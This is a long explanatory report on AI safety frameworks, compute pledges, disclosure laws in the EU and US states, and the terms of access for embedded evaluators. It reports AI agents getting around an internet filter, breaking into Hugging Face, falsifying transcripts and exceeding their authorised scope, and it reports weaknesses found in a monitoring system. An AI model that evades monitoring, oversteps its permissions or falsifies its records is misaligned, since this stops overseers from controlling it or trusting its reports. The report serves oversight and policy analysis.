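A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which measurements should lead to which actions. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute grew by a factor of four. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose Larkfield follows this rule, last tested a model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and has since made its methods twice as efficient. The next tests are due when a new run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, because that is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, four times the last tested level. Anthropic also promised tests every three months, in case better tools made a model more dangerous without any more training.

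Reaching the factor of four triggered only the tests. Their results determined which safeguards the model needed, and Anthropic had promised to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. The initial calculation, which a staff member could do, involved little discretion, but deciding whether a safeguard was good enough involved more.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite based on roadmaps of planned safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its promise to pause without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The decision to pause therefore depends partly on competitors' progress, which the framework doesn't measure. Even an auditor with complete access to Anthropic would need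 information about other companies to establish whether it had such a lead.

The measurements have also become vaguer. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against a 2024 baseline. Nobody has an instrument that can measure this. Such thresholds are closer to what people fear than a multiple of compute is, but the developer has to argue that a model has or hasn't reached them.

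It is also unclear what follows from Anthropic's announcement of 10 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, together with unspecified new steps on safety and security. Under the 2023 policy, a reader could at least have asked whether the matching safeguards were in place and, if not, why training continued.

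Some would like governments, rather than developers, to decide what action a measure triggers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would get incentives to move compute and talent to other uses, such as serving customers and developing new applications. The company's division of compute, now just a statistic for researchers, would then determine whether it had complied.

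### What stopped OpenAI's training

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI linked the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face.

An incident, not a score, led to this decision. The agents' capabilities mattered, since a weaker model could not have broken in, but OpenAI had known for months that its models were good at hacking. It first learned from transcripts how they would behave in a research run.

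The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the second pause to a smaller event on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause of all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to earlier incidents over the summer.

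One query to a chatbot does little harm, so the incident alone can't explain a pause of that size. OpenAI must have judged that the agent's success pointed to a risk in its other runs, for example because the same filter protected them or because similar models would find similar gaps. The earlier incidents made this easier to believe. A simple count of incidents would not have shown this risk, because the count rose by only one.

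A developer must also decide when to end a pause. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It could have named a test, such as a month in which outside testers failed to get an agent past the new filter. Without a test, an observer cannot tell whether a pause ended because the problem was solved or because the pause had become expensive.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to how a framework is supposed to work, with release depending on tests done beforehand. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved it because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

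"Reliably" implies a rate, which has to be compared with a limit. OpenAI probably had a figure for how often the model overstepped, but the press reports give neither that figure nor a limit that it exceeded. The decision is therefore best described as a judgement about test results. Had Larkfield promised to release a model only if it exceeded its permissions in fewer than one task in 10,000, it would have needed about 30,000 varied test tasks without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the model met the limit. One failure would have led to an argument about whether it counted. A fixed limit like this takes a lot of testing, but it would let an outsider check the decision, and it would bind the company even when a good model narrowly missed the limit.

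In all three cases, OpenAI acted against its immediate commercial interest, which is some evidence that these records can change decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether they do so consistently, because nobody outside the company has a full list of the occasions when similar evidence existed and the work continued. The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in are known examples.

### A fifth of the compute

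Developers sometimes promise to devote compute to safety work instead of promising restraint. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

By May 2024, both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune then reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. Its sources, about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that nobody had told the team how the 20 per cent would be calculated.

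Without that rule, even an auditor with every record could not have determined whether OpenAI was breaking its promise. Suppose Larkfield made the same pledge when its chips could perform 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, and its total use then doubled every year, from 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year to 80 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the fourth. It would use 150 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the four years.

| What "20 per cent" refers to | Compute owed (10²⁵ FLOP) | Share of the four-year total |
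|---|---|---|
| One year's output of the chips secured at the time | 2 | 1.3% |
| Four years' output of the chips secured at the time | 8 | 5.3% |
| All compute that Larkfield uses in the four years | 30 | 20% |

The wording of OpenAI's pledge suggests the first or second row, since compute "secured to date" is a fixed amount. Many readers probably took it to mean the third. The difference is a factor of 15 and comes entirely from the denominator.

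The pledge also had no schedule. Larkfield could owe 8 units, provide none for three years, and deliver everything in the fourth. When the reports about OpenAI appeared, ten of the 48 months had passed, so the company could have argued that it still had time. That argument became much weaker once OpenAI had dissolved the team that was supposed to use the compute.

It is also unclear what counts as safety work, and the same problem complicates exemptions from a compute total. OpenAI's pledge named a narrower subject than safety work in general, but methods for controlling very capable models can also improve ordinary products. If Larkfield could relabel its existing refusal training as safety work, it might meet the pledge without running any new experiments.

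Anthropic's September 2026 publication comes closest to supplying the missing definitions. Mint reports that, in a sample week from 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute for AI R&D and about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven R&D. This gives a denominator and a period, but Ghaffary describes the same two figures as the share of the company's "computing resources" that went to "safety monitoring", which changes the denominator and the category. In Larkfield's first account, R&D took 12 of the 20 units, so 6 per cent of R&D compute would be 3.6 per cent of the total.

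The category matters especially because Anthropic monitors every action of its research agents. If the monitors' compute counts as safety work, the total will rise with the number of agents, even if the company does no more safety research. One week's share is also weak evidence of the share over a year, because a large training run that started on 21 July would have lowered the week's figure and a big safety experiment would have raised it.

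The 6 per cent is a measurement rather than a promise, so Anthropic could halve the share without breaking its word. An outside check would have been a start. According to Globaia, a website that summarises METR's findings, an examination of how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety was planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached any conclusions.

No large developer appears to have made a pledge in 2025 or 2026 that fixes the denominator, the period and the category. Such a pledge would not be hard to write. Larkfield could promise that each quarter at least 15 per cent of its R&D compute, counted in FLOP and including failed experiments, will go to safety research, excluding monitoring and any training of models it sells. It already labels the jobs on its chips to control costs. An auditor could draw a few hundred of the jobs labelled "safety" at random,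 read what they were for, and recalculate the share.

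## What must developers record and disclose by law?

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws and the European Union's AI Act require particular documents and reports of serious incidents, and mostly use a compute threshold to decide who must produce them. None of them requires a developer to keep an audit log of how it built a model or to publish a full compute account.

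| | EU: large models | EU: high-risk systems | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Providers and users of AI in sensitive areas | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
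| What they record | Training compute, energy, tests, incidents | Automatic logs of use | Safety framework, model reports, risks of internal use, incidents | As in California, plus ownership | As in New York, plus a yearly audit |
| Who receives it | AI Office | Regulators, on request | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the Department of Financial Services | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
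| How soon | Two weeks for crossing the threshold, "without undue delay" for incidents | On request | 15 days for incidents | 72 hours for incidents | 72 hours for incidents |
| How long it is kept | 10 years, for foreign providers' documentation | At least six months | Five years, for redacted passages | As in California | As in California, but longer for audit reports |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Generally the same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | As in New York |

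### Large models in the European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems built from them. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, except for some who release their models freely. Under Annex XI, this must include the compute used for training, the training time, and the energy consumption. A provider that has not measured the energy may estimate it from the compute. Providers must give the documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, if the Office asks for it, but they do not have to publish it.

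The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places further duties on the provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, which it usually knows before training starts. It must do so even if it argues that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, and document and report serious incidents.

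The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a provider for breaking the rules or for giving incomplete or misleading information. The July 2026 amendments also expand the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

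The Commission's right to ask for more matters because the standard documentation is only a summary. Larkfield's documentation would include its test results and a figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its released model, but it would not have to include the safety lead's waiver. The Commission could ask how Larkfield decided which tests to run, and Larkfield would have to hand over any relevant entries it had kept.

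### Logs of systems in use

The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI that sorts job applications, scores people for credit, identifies people by their faces, or serves as a safety component in certain products. Article 12, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires such systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs should help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and monitor it after it goes on sale.

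The Act lists in detail what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. Both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

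These logs cover a system's use, not its development. Suppose a bank uses Larkfield's model to assess loan applications. The bank's log would help an investigator find out when the system assessed a particular customer. It would not record that coding agent 7 changed Larkfield's scoring code months before the bank had the model. The Act's closest equivalent to an audit log of development is a requirement that a high-risk system's documentation include test logs, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. That duty falls on the loan system's provider, which might not be Larkfield.

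These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

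### Federal reporting in the United States, 2023 to 2025

Until January 2025, the US government had more legal power to obtain developers' compute records than any state has now. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, including planned runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this as the first compute threshold in use. Companies also had to report the model's safety test results and how they protected its weights.

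The order also covered hardware. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, linked by a fast network, had to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, or about half as many using 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster with that peak speed performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The government could therefore have compared a company's reported runs with the capacity of its clusters, though the order did not require the company to explain how it had used the remaining capacity.

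In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making these reports quarterly. Companies would have had to declare the large training runs and computing clusters they planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had adopted the rule.

California's legislature also approved a compute threshold in Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, the bill would have treated a covered model as a new one, with its own duties, if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The laws that California and other states have passed since then do not have this fine-tuning threshold.

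### Three state laws

California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York followed that December with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the governor negotiated changes to the act and signed them into law in March 2026. Illinois passed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026.

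All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved.

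Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model would have to help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

The model reports do not have to state training compute. A developer works out for itself whether it has crossed 10²⁶, and the laws do not specifically require it to send anyone the calculation. If Larkfield built its smaller model at ten times the scale, the total would be 8.1 × 10²⁵ under the Commission's rules and 16.5 × 10²⁵ under those of Casper and colleagues. The state definitions mention the original run and later modifications, but not teacher models or discarded branches, so Larkfield could reasonably choose the lower figure and conclude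 that it had no duties.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. New York's new office for AI can also make rules that require more information, so it could ask for compute totals without a new law.

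### Incidents, retention and audits

The three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

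It is doubtful whether the break-in at Hugging Face would count. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage of $1 billion. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts, in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But METR found only small trials of falsification, and OpenAI could have argued that these did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If that argument were accepted, these laws would not require a company to report an attack by its own agents on another company.

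California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. All three require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. But a reporting deadline would have done little to shorten the delay in the Hugging Face case, because most of it came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

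None of the three laws sets a retention period for transcripts, training logs or approval records. The five-year period in the table applies only to information that a developer removes from a published document, for example to protect a trade secret. Larkfield could delete all its transcripts after 30 days and still comply, unless a lawsuit or investigation required it to preserve them.

The laws do make the waiver of 2 April more serious. If Larkfield were a large frontier developer and its framework promised two rounds of cyber tests, releasing the model after one would break the law in California. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but would first have to learn of the violation. California and Illinois protect employees who report such violations if their job involves managing these risks. New York's act has no comparable section.

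Illinois provides a more regular way to find violations. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say this goes significantly further than California or New York. An earlier draft of California's law included a similar duty, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow (California State Assembly, *SB 53*), but the final law left it out. A separate Californian measure, AB 1405, provides for a public register of AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one.

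The Illinois auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any important departures and the reasons for them, and its internal controls. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state.

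Larkfield's auditor would probably be entitled to see the entry for the waiver and would have to report the safety lead's reason. Without that entry, the auditor might find only that the second test result was missing. The auditor checks Larkfield against its own framework, so if the framework promised only one round of tests, the auditor would have no departure to report.

### A model that never leaves the company

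Suppose Larkfield approves a new training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 October 2026. The model is ready at the end of January 2027, and for the next four months only Larkfield's own staff and agents use it, mainly to write code and run experiments.

The AI Office might learn of the model before anyone else. The run's total compute is three times the European threshold, and Larkfield knows this when it approves the run. If it plans to sell the model in the EU after the four months, it should notify the Commission by 15 October. The notification would be based on the compute estimate in the training plan, so the Office would know the model's estimated training compute more than three months before anyone used the model, but not what Larkfield's agents later did with it.

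If Larkfield has no plans to sell the model, the Office will probably learn nothing. The Act places its duties on providers, which it defines as those who put a model on the market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, also exclude models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether writing code for Larkfield's next commercial model would count as essential. Larkfield could also leave open whether to sell the model and argue that the two weeks had not started.

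No state authority would learn of the model either, because 3 × 10²⁵ is less than a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. Even if another of Larkfield's models crossed that threshold, the reports on internal use would only have to cover frontier models, which this one is not. Larkfield's compute account would show the run, and its transcripts would show the agents' four months of work, but none of these laws would require Larkfield to send either to a state.

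With ten times the compute, enough revenue and operations in all three states, Larkfield would have to send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are normally due every three months, so the first would arrive around the end of April, while the model was still in internal use. They would go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the Department of Financial Services in New York and the emergency management agency in Illinois.

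California also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing. If Larkfield chose to send summaries every six months, it could start and finish the four months of internal use between two summaries. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to the change.

The summaries would come from Larkfield's risk assessment and would not have to include the model's training compute, the number of agents that used it or any part of a transcript. The public would not see them, because all three states exempt them from public records requests. Larkfield would have to publish a report on the model itself only when it released the model to others.

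Under the federal order of 2023, the government would have known about the larger run while Larkfield was planning it. That order would not have covered the smaller run either, but Larkfield would have had to report its cluster if it was large enough.

### Burden, secrets and small firms

Developers must follow several of these laws at once. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because their rules are largely harmonised and developers operate nationwide. The texts support the second view on most points. Many passages are identical, so a developer could write one framework for all three states and use the 72-hour limit everywhere. But the developer would still have to report a single incident to four offices, two of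 them in Illinois, and only Illinois requires the audit.

A federal law could replace this arrangement, but none appears to exist yet. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Even without pre-emption, each state can accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own. In California and New York, this covers only incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its entire act, but only if the rule also required independent audits.

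In Europe, the complaint about burden has already led to a change in the law. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay for high-risk systems by noting that late technical standards and national supervisory bodies had made compliance harder than expected. That is a good reason to postpone duties that depend on a standard, but a weaker one to postpone basic logs, because a company can record when a system ran and who checked its output without a standard. The amendments also aim to maintain the level of protection, but they delay the Act's logging requirement for these systems by at least 16 months.

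Disclosure can also expose trade secrets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California, where developers publish their reports, with the EU, where they give the corresponding information to regulators. California limits the risk by letting developers redact trade secrets and details that could harm security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The risk is also limited under current state laws because they do not require the figures that competitors would want most, such as how a company divides its compute. It would be much greater under a law that required the itemised account that Casper and colleagues propose.

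Defenders of compute thresholds usually answer complaints about burden by saying that the thresholds spare small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this among the main advantages of using compute. The states protect smaller firms further with the revenue limit. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

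For those large developers, the penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue of $500 million. The European maximum for a company of that size would be at least 3 per cent, or $15 million. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, while a repeat violation in New York would cost at most $3 million. A state could seek several penalties at once, and a lawsuit would attract publicity, but the fine alone would rarely outweigh the value of releasing a major model on time.

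For Europe's high-risk systems, the duty to keep logs depends on what a system is for, not on its compute, so the reply about small firms does not work there. A company with ten employees that sells software for sorting job applications has to build in automatic logs, even if it trained its model on a single chip. The Act lets small and medium-sized companies provide simpler technical documentation, and the July amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms, but Article 12 has no lighter logging rule for either group.

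## Who controls the records, and what may outsiders see and publish?

Even when a law requires a record, the developer usually writes it and stores the only complete copy. Control over a record consists of the powers to create, keep, read, publish from and delete it. Larkfield has all five over the entry of 2 April. An outsider can use the waiver as evidence only if she can read it, and reading it achieves little if Larkfield decides what she may publish.

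Other readers typically have some of these powers, though the details depend on the contract and the country:

| Reader | Create | Keep | Read | Publish | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Entries she makes in her job | No, the copies belong to the company | What her job requires | Only with permission, apart from protected whistleblowing | Sometimes, if the system allows it |
| Paid auditor | Her own working papers | Her notes, unless the contract forbids it | What the contract or a law provides | A report, often to the client first | No |
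| Embedded evaluator | Her own notes and test results | Often only on the company's devices | Agreed systems and staff | Findings, after redaction | No |
| Regulator | Can require some records to exist | Copies it has obtained | What it may demand by law | Within confidentiality rules | Only its own copies |
| Court | Rarely | Can order the company to preserve records | Through the parties' lawyers | Evidence used in open court, unless sealed | Can order or forbid deletion |

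An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to internal systems and staff.

A company can keep evidence but make it inaccessible, as OpenAI did when it encrypted its research model after the Hugging Face break-in.

Courts have the strongest powers, but they usually act after harm has occurred. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand relevant internal messages and approval records that OpenAI would not have to show an evaluator.

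### From promises to terms

Illinois will not require yearly audits until 2028, so for now an embedded evaluator has only the powers the developer grants her. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems.

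On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists its pledges, which include monitoring what AI systems can do, checking whether they follow human intentions, and working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". It does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could claim to satisfy it with a week of testing or with a permanent team of evaluators in its offices.

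The terms of three arrangements from 2026 show how much the details vary:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July to 11 August | Announced 15 October | Announced 16 November, for four months |
| Outside staff | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Systems | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Material on agreed models, periods and questions |
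| Employees | Some technical staff | Encouraged to share as they would with colleagues | Those OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | A broad summary | Findings, without prior approval | Two reports |
| Redactions | Sensitive information | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including supporting evidence |
| May the evaluator reveal a redaction? | Not independently | Yes, and dispute it | Yes, and explain its effect |

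### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic may request redactions in the same three categories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction it considers unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

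When a reviewer uses the right to object, readers learn that something is missing, but they still can't see the evidence. For example, readers largely had to trust METR's October estimate of how much AI had contributed to Anthropic's acceleration because of the company's redactions.

Excluding model architecture could also make a compute total harder to check. CNA refers only to "certain" architectural details, and it is not public whether these include the number of parameters. If they do, METR cannot publish a compute total based on the architecture, though it could still publish one based on the hardware if Anthropic lets it see the necessary records.

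Anthropic places outside evaluators in three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and also has access similar to an employee's.

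Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. It seems reasonable to give a new evaluator limited access at first, but an evaluator that hopes for better terms has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

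### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI divided the work among four organisations. Apollo is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases that the company's tests and monitors missed. Transluce, a non-profit research group, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

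METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitors, but have not settled its scope. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would learn nothing from its work about these models, which usually get the least outside testing.

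Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It may later request redactions from Apollo's reports, including of evidence behind the conclusions. According to Apollo, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material or request redactions simply because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can list the questions it could not assess and explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

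The rule on what employees say is stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose Larkfield had the same rule, and an engineer told an evaluator that the safety lead had waived the second round of cyber tests to meet a launch date. The evaluator could publish the waiver if she found the log entry. She could publish the reason only if she also found it in writing or Larkfield confirmed it. If Larkfield refused, she could not report what the engineer had told her, but she could say that Larkfield had declined to confirm something relevant and explain how this limited her conclusions.

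The rule protects a company from rumours and employees who are mistaken. It also gives the company a say over evidence of why people did what they did, which is the kind of evidence an audit log is least likely to contain.

Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. A worried employee therefore cannot use Apollo as a confidential channel. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, adds that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index partly from Slack messages, so an outsider without access to Slack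 could not have checked it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. The terms still fall well short of employee-like access, because an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without an approved list.

Employees may also be reluctant to speak. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration. thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. All three consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's promise.

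None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy. Transluce plans a study in early 2027 of how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model, which would come closer to covering this. Evaluators working at Larkfield under terms like those in the four agreements could spend months on its models and never come across the waiver.

### A 61-page report and a public summary

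The summer pilot at OpenAI gave outsiders deeper access to one system but let them publish less about it. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or get around security restrictions. CNA reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

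OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this. They said the pilot was never meant to make the system fully transparent, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Withholding some of the detail is easy to defend, since a full account of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it, including a later model that read the report. This argument is much weaker once the company has fixed the weaknesses and somebody has checked the repairs.

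The terms on redaction are harder to defend. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the removals. So a reader cannot tell whether a subject is missing because the evaluators left it out, because OpenAI removed it or because nobody looked at it.

### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies were still asking on 5 October for strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed, and a week later Anthropic announced the terms for METR.

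Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. This reply is compatible with the Reuters report, because it confirms that the approval Reuters described applies to some evaluators.

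OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The terms of the summer pilot did not follow that practice.

The companies' main concern is that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. This is a realistic risk because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators from being embedded at one developer while working at another. The bar would address the problem more directly. It would also interfere less with the work, because people speak less openly when their employer is watching.

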